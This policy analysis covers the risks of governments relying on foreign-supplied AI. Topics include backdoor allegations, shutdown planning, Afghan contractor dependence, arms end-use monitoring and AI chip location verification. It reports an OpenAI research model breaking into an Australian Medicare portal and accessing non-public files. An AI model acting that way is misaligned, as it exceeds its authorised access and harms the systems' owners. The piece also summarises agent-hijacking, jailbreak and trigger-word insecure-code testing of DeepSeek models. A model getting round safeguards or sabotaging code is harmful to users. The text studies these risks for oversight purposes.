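Testers can measure political slant and poor security directly, without having to find a secret signal. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The DeepSeek models were far more susceptible to *agent hijacking*, in which malicious instructions divert an AI agent from its task. One of them was 12 times as likely as the American models to be hijacked, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds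 China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. When testers used jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests and the American models with 8 percent.

Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the three DeepSeek models in the evaluation repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the four American models. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese. A recipient should therefore test for slant in every language its staff will use.

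None of this shows that there is a backdoor. Anyone can exploit a model that is easy to hijack, so the weakness gives DeepSeek no private access. The slant may well be deliberate, but it has a public explanation. Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A foreign ministry may have good reason to reject a model trained that way, whether or not the developer meant to influence foreigners.

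CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the results as evidence that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but most governments that use American AI are also relying on foreign AI. The measurements may be sound, but a third country would benefit from having someone else repeat them and test the American models for slants too.

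The American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write insecure code when the prompt contained some politically sensitive terms. Its researchers took 50 programming tasks, added 121 combinations of trigger words, and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. These words described the customer or the setting and had no bearing on the programming. Without them, 19 percent of the answers contained vulnerabilities, against 16 percent for a Western open model, as Lawfare reports. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 percent, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. The model refused 45 percent of requests that mentioned Falun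 Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, according to heise online's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code with Politically Sensitive Terms*.

Because the programming tasks stayed the same, the experiment is good evidence that the political words caused the difference, but it cannot show why. DeepSeek might have trained the model to sabotage certain customers, but training it to avoid political subjects could also have made it worse at unrelated tasks. The second explanation seems more likely, since raising the rate of unsafe code from 19 to 27 percent would be a clumsy form of sabotage.

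Proving that a supplier left a way in deliberately would require training records, accounts from people who worked on the model, or a flaw that repeatedly gave the same party access.

A ministry can run a similar test with only black-box access. It writes pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or place, then has someone who cannot see the prompts grade the answers. It needs about 400 independent answers to each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

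### Chips, a headquarters and buses

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 AI chip and submit supporting material, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to China to resume about two weeks earlier.

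The regulator's statement, which TRT World quotes, gave two grounds: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. Neither ground comes from examining an H20, so the backdoor remains an allegation. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The American tracking proposals might help against smuggling, but they had given a foreign buyer a reason to distrust the chips.

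China paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and Huawei supplied some of its computing equipment. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing people inside the organisation, reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Technicians had reportedly noticed the traffic in January 2017 because it peaked between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty.

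China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd, and the chair of the African Union Commission also dismissed it. Huawei denied that its equipment had leaked data. No network logs or forensic report have been made public, so the alleged transfers remain unconfirmed. Logs could show whether the data went to Shanghai, but investigators would need further evidence to establish who arranged the transfers.

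Norway provides much better evidence, because a buyer tested the equipment and published the results. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL at an isolated site inside a mountain. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL could not receive software updates over the air. Yutong could access its bus remotely for updates and diagnostics, and a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter had also been worried about the cameras, but found that they were not connected to the internet.

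Yutong called remote control technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says updates need the operator's explicit approval and do not affect the systems that control the vehicle. So the test showed remote access, but that Yutong could stop a bus is an inference, which the company disputes. Ruter's report describes no case in which Yutong misused its access.

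Ruter also found that the Yutong bus has only one connection to the outside, so Ruter can easily disconnect it, or delay incoming updates and inspect them first. Ruter is also adding firewalls and tightening its security requirements for future purchases. These measures help protect against outsiders as well as the manufacturer. Experts had found vulnerabilities, since fixed, in a Chinese update platform whose customers include Yutong.

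### Deciding without proof

A recipient that cannot rule out hidden access has to trust the supplier or do without the system. Suppose a system saves an army $10 million a year, but the army would lose $5 billion if an enemy used a hidden cut-off in wartime. The army should buy the system only if it thinks the yearly chance of that loss is below 1 in 500. No available test of a large model can establish a figure that low, so the decision depends mostly on how much the army trusts the supplier and the supplier's government.

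Going without the system also has drawbacks, and the obvious alternative may come from another foreign supplier whose product the army cannot inspect either. Some recipients can reduce the damage a backdoor could do, even if they cannot find it. Ruter does this for its buses with firewalls. A visa agency could run a second model from an unrelated supplier and send every disagreement to an officer, although this costs more and fails if both models have the same fault.

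Honest suppliers also suffer from the lack of proof. Nvidia cannot easily demonstrate that a chip with billions of transistors contains no secret function, and a customer has the same difficulty checking Anthropic's statement that it has no kill switch. A government that wants to favour its own industry can therefore easily raise suspicion, and the supplier may lose sales even if the suspicion is false.

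## Can a recipient change a supplied system, or stop it without harm?

Ruter can disconnect its Chinese buses from the mobile network and still drive them, but a ministry that disconnects from a cloud model can no longer use it. Most supplied systems fall between these two cases. Every recipient will eventually want to change a setting, move to another version, or stop a system that has gone wrong.

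### What needs changing after delivery

The table covers four things recipients often need to change. Under a *licence*, the recipient runs the system on its own machines but the weights stay closed. Under a *managed service*, the supplier runs it in the cloud.

| What may need changing | Licence | Managed service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold (the score at which the system flags a case) | The recipient, if the supplier has left the setting open | The recipient, within the range on offer | The recipient |
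| Languages | The supplier, usually for a fee | The supplier; some let customers fine-tune a copy, which stays on the supplier's machines | The recipient or a company it hires, given local examples and chips |
| Rules of use | The contract sets the limits; the recipient can add stricter rules | The supplier's acceptable-use policy (its contractual rules for customers) and the model's refusals set the limits, and the supplier can revise both | The public licence sets the limits, which the maker can rarely enforce; the recipient can train refusals away |
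| Model version | The supplier makes new versions; the recipient decides when to install them | The supplier decides which versions to offer, and until when | The recipient, which can keep one version for good |

Most recipients control the alarm threshold, but setting it well takes skill. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 visa applications a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. At a threshold of 70, the system catches 900 frauds and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest applicants, or 1,980 people. At 80, it catches 700 frauds and wrongly flags 0.5 percent, or 495 people. Raising the threshold spares 1,485 honest applicants and lets through 200 more frauds. The choice is the agency's, but it needs local test cases to estimate these numbers. An agency without them will probably leave the threshold where the supplier set it, which may have been for another country's applicants.

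Whether a language gets added to a system depends largely on who has a reason to add it. A supplier has little reason to improve a system's Somali for one small customer. With an open-weight model, that customer could pay a university or a local company to fine-tune the model on a few thousand translated files.

It is harder to judge whether recipients should be able to remove a model's refusals. A hosted model may refuse to answer an army bomb-disposal school's questions about explosives, and only the supplier can lift that restriction. The school's engineers could retrain an open-weight model to answer, but people who want to build bombs could do the same.

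Each of these changes produces a system that the supplier may never have tested, so the recipient has to run its own cases again.

### When the supplier replaces or retires a model

Many cloud services let customers choose between a dated version and a general name that always leads to the newest version. The dated version protects an agency from overnight updates, but only until the supplier retires it.

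In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. After the retirement date, requests to that model fail. A visa service built on it would stop working unless the agency had already switched to another model.

Sixty days is enough for a company that only has to change a model's name in its code, but the agency also has to test the replacement. Suppose it works in five languages and wants to confirm an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each. It needs 15,000 cases with no errors, and two officers would take more than six weeks to check them. That leaves about two weeks to choose a replacement, rewrite its instructions, reset the threshold and get the minister's approval. If the replacement fails the test, the agency has no time to try another. Checking only the answers that changed would save most of this work, but the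 agency must have stored the old model's answers before the supplier withdraws it.

Retiring a model can also remove evidence. If an applicant appeals in November against a refusal in March, the agency may be unable to rerun the model that flagged the file. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise does not give customers access to them.

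Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody else can withdraw it. But its maker may stop fixing it, and a company that hosts it for the government may stop doing so. A model that is not updated also becomes outdated. For example, one that checks passports will not recognise designs introduced after its training, and fraudsters have years to learn what it misses.

### Six steps to a safe shutdown

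Shutting a system down safely takes six steps, and a recipient without trained staff can fail at any of them.

1. *Notice the fault.* Someone has to compare the system's decisions with a sample that officers have decided by hand. Without a statistician, an agency may treat each wrongly flagged applicant as a separate complaint and never see the pattern.
2. *Have the authority to stop.* A named official needs the power to order a halt at any hour without waiting for the minister. If nobody on the staff can judge how serious the fault is, the duty officer will call the supplier, which has a commercial reason to advise patience.
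3. *Cut the system off.* Technicians must close every route through which the system acts, including scheduled jobs, copies in regional offices, and the passwords it holds for other databases. An untrained team may switch off the main server and leave a nightly job sending out refusals.
4. *Switch to a fallback.* Officers, an older program or a second supplier's system must take over the work. Without practice, staff will find out during the emergency whether the fallback works.
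5. *Preserve the evidence.* Investigators will need the inputs, outputs, settings and version number. Staff who restart a server to see if that helps can erase the memory that showed the fault, and a cloud supplier may delete its logs after a few weeks.
6. *Restart.* The agency should confirm that the cause has gone, rerun its local tests, and begin with a small share of cases. If it has no tests, it will restart when the supplier says the problem is fixed.

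The agency must turn on logging when it installs the system, because technicians responding to a fault cannot preserve logs that the system never kept.

An agency that can switch off an AI system may still be unable to do so without harm. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 applications a day. Its system decides 1,600 of them, and 20 officers decide the other 400. Before automation, 100 officers handled them all. If the agency stops the system, 1,600 applications a day go unanswered. Hiring and training another 80 officers might take 60 working days, by which time 96,000 people would be waiting. A director who foresees that queue has a strong reason to leave a faulty system running, even with the authority to stop it.

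Even this estimate assumes that the recruits have usable records and experienced colleagues. They will be slow and often wrong if the old case files open only in the supplier's software, or if the officers who knew how people forge documents have retired. The agency could preserve those skills by having officers decide a random 5 percent of applications without the system. That is 100 applications a day, enough work for five officers, and their decisions would also provide new test cases.

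An army cannot delay its response to incoming missiles, so it has to pay continuously for both its air-defence system and a ready fallback.

### OpenAI's halt system and the Medicare breach

A leading developer can stop its own models quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

Someone has to notice a problem before the order is given, and monitoring for problems is expensive. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited estimates that monitoring models takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models use to produce their output. If costs rose in proportion, a ministry spending $1 million a year to run a model would need another $200,000 to monitor it, plus the cost of paying staff to respond to alarms.

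*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for long tasks and released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. The pause was relatively easy because the model was in limited internal use. A ministry that ran its visa service on the model would have needed a fallback the same day.

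Even with these resources, OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice that one of its models had broken into Australian government systems. On 18 June 2026, a research model looking into health costs gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the model for its own research, not supplying it to Australia, and the model reached the portal from outside.

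The model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It accessed public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Neither side has found evidence that it reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model also wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported in September that investigators were still examining this claim, which OpenAI's published account did not corroborate.

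OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after a different incident. It emailed Services Australia, the government agency responsible, on 10 September. Albanese said this had taken "way too long", as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

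The agency lost time too. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Of the 96 days between the break-in and that first question, about 58 passed before OpenAI noticed, 26 while it investigated, and 12 after it sent the email. A 35-second halt would not have helped in the first 58 days, because nobody knew about the break-in.

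A paying government could protect itself better with a contract that sets a deadline for notice and names a contact on each side. Australia had no such contract for this model, so the breach is poor evidence of how OpenAI treats its customers. It is better evidence about detection and response. Australia has a capable cybersecurity agency, and the warning still took five days to reach it. A warning would probably take longer to reach a ministry with no security team.

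### The Afghan Air Force

The Afghan Air Force depended on foreign contractors to keep its aircraft flying, and it had no fallback when its supplier left. A ministry may depend in the same way on a supplier's engineers to keep an AI system running.

The United States had spent more than $8.5 billion on Afghanistan's air forces since 2010, according to *Afghan Air Forces* (2022) by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for spending there. In March 2020, Afghan mechanics did 95 percent of the maintenance on the Mi-17, a Soviet-designed helicopter they had long used. They did 40 percent on two types of light aircraft and 30 percent or less on the other four types. Contractors did all the maintenance on the American UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters. On paper, the air force had 152 people in Black Hawk maintenance posts, but American advisers later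 told SIGAR that none of its staff were Black Hawk mechanics.

In 2017, advisers expected the Afghans to maintain their Mi-17 helicopters entirely by themselves by 2019. But the Pentagon was replacing the Mi-17 with the Black Hawk, which the advisers attributed to American protests against Russia's annexation of Crimea and a lack of Russian spare parts. The switch delayed self-sufficiency until at least 2030, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). A ministry faces a smaller version of this problem when a supplier retires an AI model that the ministry's staff have learned to test and correct.

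In February 2020, the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops and contractors within 14 months. The Afghan government was not a party to the deal. In January 2021, SIGAR sent the Pentagon an audit recommending a plan to keep up essential maintenance if the contractors had to leave, and all three commands responsible agreed. The audit became public only a year later, as Gannon reported for the Associated Press.

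Contractors began to end their on-site maintenance of Afghan Air Force aircraft in May 2021. The share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77 percent in April and May to 39 percent in June. For the AC-208, a light attack aircraft, the share fell from roughly 93 percent to 63 percent, according to *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* reported that five of the seven aircraft types became less ready in June.

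The loss of contractors was probably not the only reason readiness fell. The Taliban were advancing, and the air force carried out 491 attacks in June, so its aircraft needed more repairs just as the mechanics left. Readiness fell more for the Black Hawk, which Afghans could not maintain, than for the AC-208, on which they did 40 percent of the maintenance. This is consistent with dependence having mattered, but two aircraft types are too few to prove it.

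As an improvised fallback, American contractors then gave Afghan mechanics repair lessons over Zoom, and the US military was prepared to move aircraft to a third country for repair, according to Task & Purpose. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, told SIGAR that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of action within months and that neither government had a plan to get them flying again. Soldiers at isolated bases ran out of ammunition, or died because no helicopter could evacuate them.

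The closest parallel to AI is CoreIMS, a computer system that recorded what was in the Afghan army's depots. American-funded contractors owned it and restricted access because US officials were worried about corruption. According to SIGAR's *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), senior officials had to ask contractors for readouts, and their staff could not change the records. Afghan officials told SIGAR that after the contractors left, they had almost no way to see the data, so they did not know what they could send to units in the field.

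The worry about corruption was reasonable, and full access might have made theft easier. A read-only copy in Kabul would have let officials find their supplies but not alter the records. But it would not have included the paper records that field units kept, which nobody had linked to the system.

### How much did the contractors' departure explain?

SIGAR's interim report of May 2022 called the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors the single most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces. The summary of its final report, published nine months later, gave more weight to older weaknesses. It said the withdrawal decision changed every later decision by the Americans, the Afghan government and the Taliban, but that 20 years of failure to build a self-sustaining force had already created the conditions for the collapse.

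Neither report isolates the effect of losing the mechanics, and several other causes came first. American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020. Afghan forces abandoned 200 checkpoints in Kandahar in December 2020, months before the contractors left. Soldiers went unpaid, President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, and most districts fell through negotiated surrender. SIGAR's acting head, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’*, said that corruption had also weakened the armed forces. The evidence strongly suggests that the contractors' departure grounded aircraft and cut off supplies, but it is much weaker on whether the government would have survived had they stayed.

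The Pentagon disputes parts of this account. It told SIGAR that the United States had built "a very capable air force" suited to fighting an insurgency, and it denied having failed to explain its withdrawal plans to the Afghan government. It had earlier pointed out that the US military itself relies on contractors for aircraft maintenance. SIGAR called the comparison faulty because American forces hire American contractors, while the Afghans depended on foreign ones. The same distinction matters for AI. The US Department of War also depends on private AI companies, but most of them are subject to American law, whereas a small state has no such authority over a foreign supplier. The official Afghanistan War Commission is investigating the war and expects to publish its final report in August 2027.

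Unlike a helicopter, a model on an army's own machines does not wear out, so it could run for years after the supplier's engineers had left, with its faults uncorrected. A cloud model would stop as soon as the service ended, whether because of a fault, a bankruptcy or a decision by the supplier or its government. The recipient would have no equivalent of the weeks in which part of the Afghan fleet could still fly.

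Ghani may not have known how little his forces could do alone. A senior official told SIGAR that when commanders reported carrying out 95 percent of operations independently, Ghani took this to include supplies, intelligence and maintenance. The official said Ghani realised only in the final months that the Americans provided nearly everything except the troops.

A minister who hears that a ministry "runs its own AI" could wrongly assume that it can manage without the supplier. The ministry could test this with a drill on an ordinary working day by blocking the supplier's accounts, forbidding staff to call the supplier, and checking which services still work by the evening.

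## What has end-use monitoring of weapons achieved?

A ministry that runs such a drill learns how much it depends on its supplier. The exporting state worries instead about whether the ministry will keep the promises it made to get the system. In *end-use monitoring*, an exporting state checks that the goods it transferred stay with the agreed user and are used for the agreed purpose. In 1996 Congress required the US government to run such checks on exported weapons, and the results give some idea of what similar checks could achieve for AI.

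### From sale to inspection

A government that receives American weapons promises to use them only for authorised purposes, not to pass them to anyone else without permission, and to keep them secure. These promises are part of the contract between the two governments for a sale, and part of a standing agreement for much military aid. If the terms don't mention purpose, the authorised purposes are those listed in US law, which include internal security and legitimate self-defence, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. "Internal security" could cover much of what a police force does.

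A recipient that substantially breaks a promise can lose its right to further weapons until the President is satisfied that the violation has stopped and will not recur. The President can let some sales continue if cutting them off would seriously harm American security.

The United States checks on exported weapons through two programmes. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers under an export licence. Embassy staff look into a buyer or middleman before the department grants the licence, or confirm afterwards that the goods reached the named user. The Defense Department (now the Department of War) runs Golden Sentry, which covers transfers between governments. Defense officials at American embassies carry out two levels of checks.

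*Routine monitoring* applies to all items. Each quarter, officials must observe at least one item, or one group of items, in each country, which they do during other work. Seeing American equipment in a military parade can count, officials in Greece said, according to GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025). For one country, the database listed more than 480,000 items under routine monitoring. If each quarterly check covered a single item, officials would see four of them a year. The embassy had one funded post for all monitoring.

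*Enhanced monitoring* applies to 19 types of sensitive equipment, including certain missiles and night-vision devices. Officials record every serial number at the start. Each year they inspect the storage sites and must see every item. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. During another inventory, an official found some night-vision devices missing.

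### What happens after a violation

Inspections find problems, but the State Department, which has to investigate them, has often lost track of the results. As of February 2025, the Defense Department's tracker listed 158 possible violations of agreements. Officials had closed 105 and left 53 open, 23 of which were more than three years old. GAO's figures imply that only 32 of the 105 closed cases had a clear finding on record.

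Two cases show how little some investigations involved. In February 2020, someone reported that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. Five years later, the case was still open and the official responsible could not remember it. In April 2022, the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was in the tracker. The case was closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO he had never investigated it.

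The State Department has reported three violations to Congress since 2019. One concerned poor security, and the other two concerned vehicles that a hostile armed group was operating in the same country. The department judged that none of the three was substantial. For most of the other incidents, it could not show that it had considered whether the law required a report.

Embassy officials also lacked clear guidance on which incidents to refer. The Defense Department's manual tells them to report every potential violation immediately, but State Department officials said they did not want to hear about every infraction. They also disagreed among themselves about which ones mattered. One wanted to know about any breach of the storage rules, while another thought an embassy could deal with a hole in a fence on its own. A defence official said that embassy staff might not report badly stored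 night-vision devices, to avoid harming relations with the host government.

These gaps matter because investigations are supposed to inform later sales. GAO selected 12 incidents in 12 countries and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. The sales were not necessarily mistakes, since some of the incidents may have been trivial, but officials assessing a sale could not easily look up what the investigators had found. Monitoring did sometimes have consequences. After one unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars. The department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including written guidance and better records.

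The 158 incidents in the tracker are weak evidence of how well recipients keep their promises, because the tracker contains only what somebody noticed and reported. Twelve came to light through news reports or social media. Recipients reported fifteen themselves, and embassy officials said that some governments were more willing or able to do this than others. The figures also do not show how many violations the prospect of an inspection prevented.

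Golden Sentry is weakest at monitoring what recipients use weapons for. GAO found in 2022 that the programme's activities were not designed to detect use for unauthorised purposes, and recommended an evaluation, which the Defense Department had not completed by December 2025. Vague terms can also make a violation hard to establish. In one case, officials suspected a recipient of using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but the State Department found no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly limited the aircraft's use. An AI contract that permits "law enforcement" would create the same difficulty.

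### Surplus equipment

The United States also gives away or cheaply sells equipment its own forces no longer need, and has delivered more than $900 million worth since 2019. GAO's December 2025 audit examined monitoring in five recipient countries and found that officials had generally completed the quarterly checks. But the Defense Department had set no performance goals for the programme, and it did not routinely ask recipients whether the equipment had given them the abilities they wanted.

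Officials learned about problems case by case. For example, one country received three vessels and then failed to provide the crews and money to run them. GAO's finding was about the programme as a whole, so someone may still know how a particular truck or ship performs. The Defense Department agreed to set goals and collect the information regularly.

A recipient can therefore pass every inspection with equipment that is of no use to it. End-use monitoring enforces the recipient's promises to the exporter, but it does not enforce the supplier's claims about the product or check whether the recipient can repair it. If an exporting state copied this system for AI, its officials might confirm that a visa agency had kept its software secure and never check whether the software wrongly flagged thousands of honest applicants.

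### Monitoring in Ukraine

Ukraine is a case in which inspectors could not travel to carry out these checks. The United States committed more than $68.2 billion in weapons and services to Ukraine between February 2022 and June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Security Assistance to Ukraine Since 2022* (2026). The most sensitive items, worth $2.61 billion by May 2024, came under enhanced monitoring.

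The American embassy in Kyiv closed because of the Russian invasion. In October 2022, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the department had too few people in Ukraine to monitor equipment as its own policy required, according to Federal Times' *Unknowns about Ukraine gear accountability revealed in watchdog report* (2024). In July, officials had started counting some weapons at transit sites in neighbouring countries, and by October they had resumed a few inventories inside Ukraine.

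As of 2 June 2023, inventories were still overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in sensitive equipment, or 59 percent, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024). The overdue rate had fallen by 27 percent since February, Federal Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024) reported.

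The inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that inventories were overdue for 12 percent of items, worth $200 million, as of 31 May 2024. The overdue share had fallen even further by value, to about 8 percent, although the stock had grown by more than half.

Several changes reduced the backlog. From December 2022, the rules allowed a recipient in a war zone to count its own equipment and report the results. Ukrainian soldiers could use barcode scanners to do this. The American armed services recorded more serial numbers before shipping the weapons, and staff at the transit sites received training and standard procedures. The embassy's monitoring office also improved its own inventory process.

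The remaining gap was in tracking American-made weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine. The database had no inventory data for 30 percent of these, and the State and Defense Departments had not agreed on who should tell the embassies in the sending and receiving countries about a transfer. AI systems that reach a ministry through resellers or a friendly government could easily drop out of an exporter's records in the same way.

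An overdue inventory means nobody had counted the item on time, and the item may have been where it should be. The January 2024 evaluation did not examine whether anyone had stolen, lost or misused the weapons, as Task & Purpose noted. The figures are good evidence that record-keeping improved, but they do not show how much equipment went missing.

### Which checks work for software?

A missile has a serial number, exists in one place, and can be fired only once. An AI system can be copied, can behave differently after an update, and can be misused without leaving the building. The table compares the two, assuming the AI runs on the recipient's own machines.

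| What the exporter wants to know | How it checks a missile | Does the check work for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Who has it? | Officials see it with the agreed unit | Largely: accounts and access logs identify users, unless staff share passwords |
| Where is it? | A visit to the storage site | For the servers, yes; other copies may be elsewhere |
| Is it secure? | Inspection of locks, fences and guards | For the building, yes; protection against hackers needs separate tests |
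| How many are there? | A count by serial number | No, because copies of a file carry no separate serial numbers |
| Has anyone altered it? | Seals, and an examination if one is broken | For one copy, by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's |
| What is it for? | Mostly from chance observations and press reports | Only if someone can read the records of its use |
| How does it behave? | Outside the inspection; trials test this | Outside the inspection; needs local tests after every update |
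| What harm has it done? | Investigation after a report of harm | Only if victims or investigators know that AI played a part |

Copying is perhaps the hardest problem to solve. Copying a one-terabyte model over a fast office network, at 10 gigabits a second, would take about 13 minutes. An inspector who visits once a year could find the original intact on its server and learn nothing about a copy in another ministry. Suppliers can make copying harder by encrypting the weights or tying them to particular chips, but a recipient that needs to retrain a model usually needs the weights in readable form.

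An inspector can use the fingerprint of a model's file to check whether the file has changed. The fingerprint changes with every legitimate update, so the inspector also needs a list of approved versions. It also changes whenever a recipient retrains the model to suit local needs. Banning all changes would make inspection easy but prevent the recipient from correcting faults.

Suppose an interior ministry buys a face-matching system to check passports at the border, and officers later use it to identify people from photographs of a protest. The servers have not moved, the doors are locked, the fingerprint matches, and every user is an authorised member of staff. An inspector who checked only these would approve the site.

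Software should be easier to monitor than a weapon in one respect, because it can log its own use. A face-matching system can record every search, with the time, the officer and the source of the picture, whereas a rifle keeps no record of whom a soldier aimed it at. An inspector who could read those logs might notice several thousand searches on the evening of a protest. But the recipient would have to keep the logs, protect them from editing and let a foreign inspector read them. Police forces and armies have strong reasons to refuse, some of them legitimate.

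Self-reporting worked well for weapons in Ukraine but would help less with AI. If Ukrainian soldiers report 40 missiles in a store, an American official can go there later and count them. The official would need the software's logs to check a ministry's report that it used the software only at the border.

Harm from software is also harder to trace. In 2023, the State Department introduced a process for handling reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. The first step is to find out whether an American weapon was involved, which fragments at the site of a strike can often establish. There is no such evidence when software contributes to a visa refusal. The applicant may never learn that software flagged the file, and the officer who signed the refusal may not know why it was flagged.

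So end-use monitoring carries over to AI best where it checks users, buildings and machines. These checks are still worth having, because a stolen targeting system is dangerous whoever the original buyer was. But they cannot show whether the recipient uses the system lawfully or whether the system works, which is what a government that lacks oversight capacity most needs help with.

### Exported AI chips

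Chips are the part of an AI system most like a missile, because officials can count them and inspect them in person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already does *end-use checks*, in which officials abroad check whether the approved user has the exported goods. It also relies on licence and trade data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

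These methods have exposed some smuggling, and prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes. But one estimate suggests that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number is very uncertain because it depends on the amount of undetected smuggling. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user, and any of them can divert a shipment. The bureau also has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

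American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some AI chip shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a 2025 Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can track a box to a warehouse, but they are of little use once somebody has unpacked the chips and installed them in a data centre.

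*Location verification* is meant to cover the years after that. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared physical inspections, inspections by post and by video, inventory software, and ways for a chip to determine its own location. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and *ping-based verification* met all four criteria.

In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,500 kilometres away, so if the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key, because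 otherwise a smuggler could leave another machine in Singapore to reply for it.

A slow response is much weaker evidence, because a busy network can also delay the signal. A chip that does not respond may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or switched off. Officials would therefore use the results to decide where to investigate.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results. An earlier study by the policy institute IAPS, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, found that software-only location verification looked feasible and relatively cheap, and suggested pairing it with a central register of chips.

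### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location verification compulsory. Under the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on the advanced chips it covers. The department could accept regular audits at the buyer's site instead of a ping, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), published by the House Rules Committee, also listed as an option certificates from American-headquartered companies that keep continuous control of the chips.

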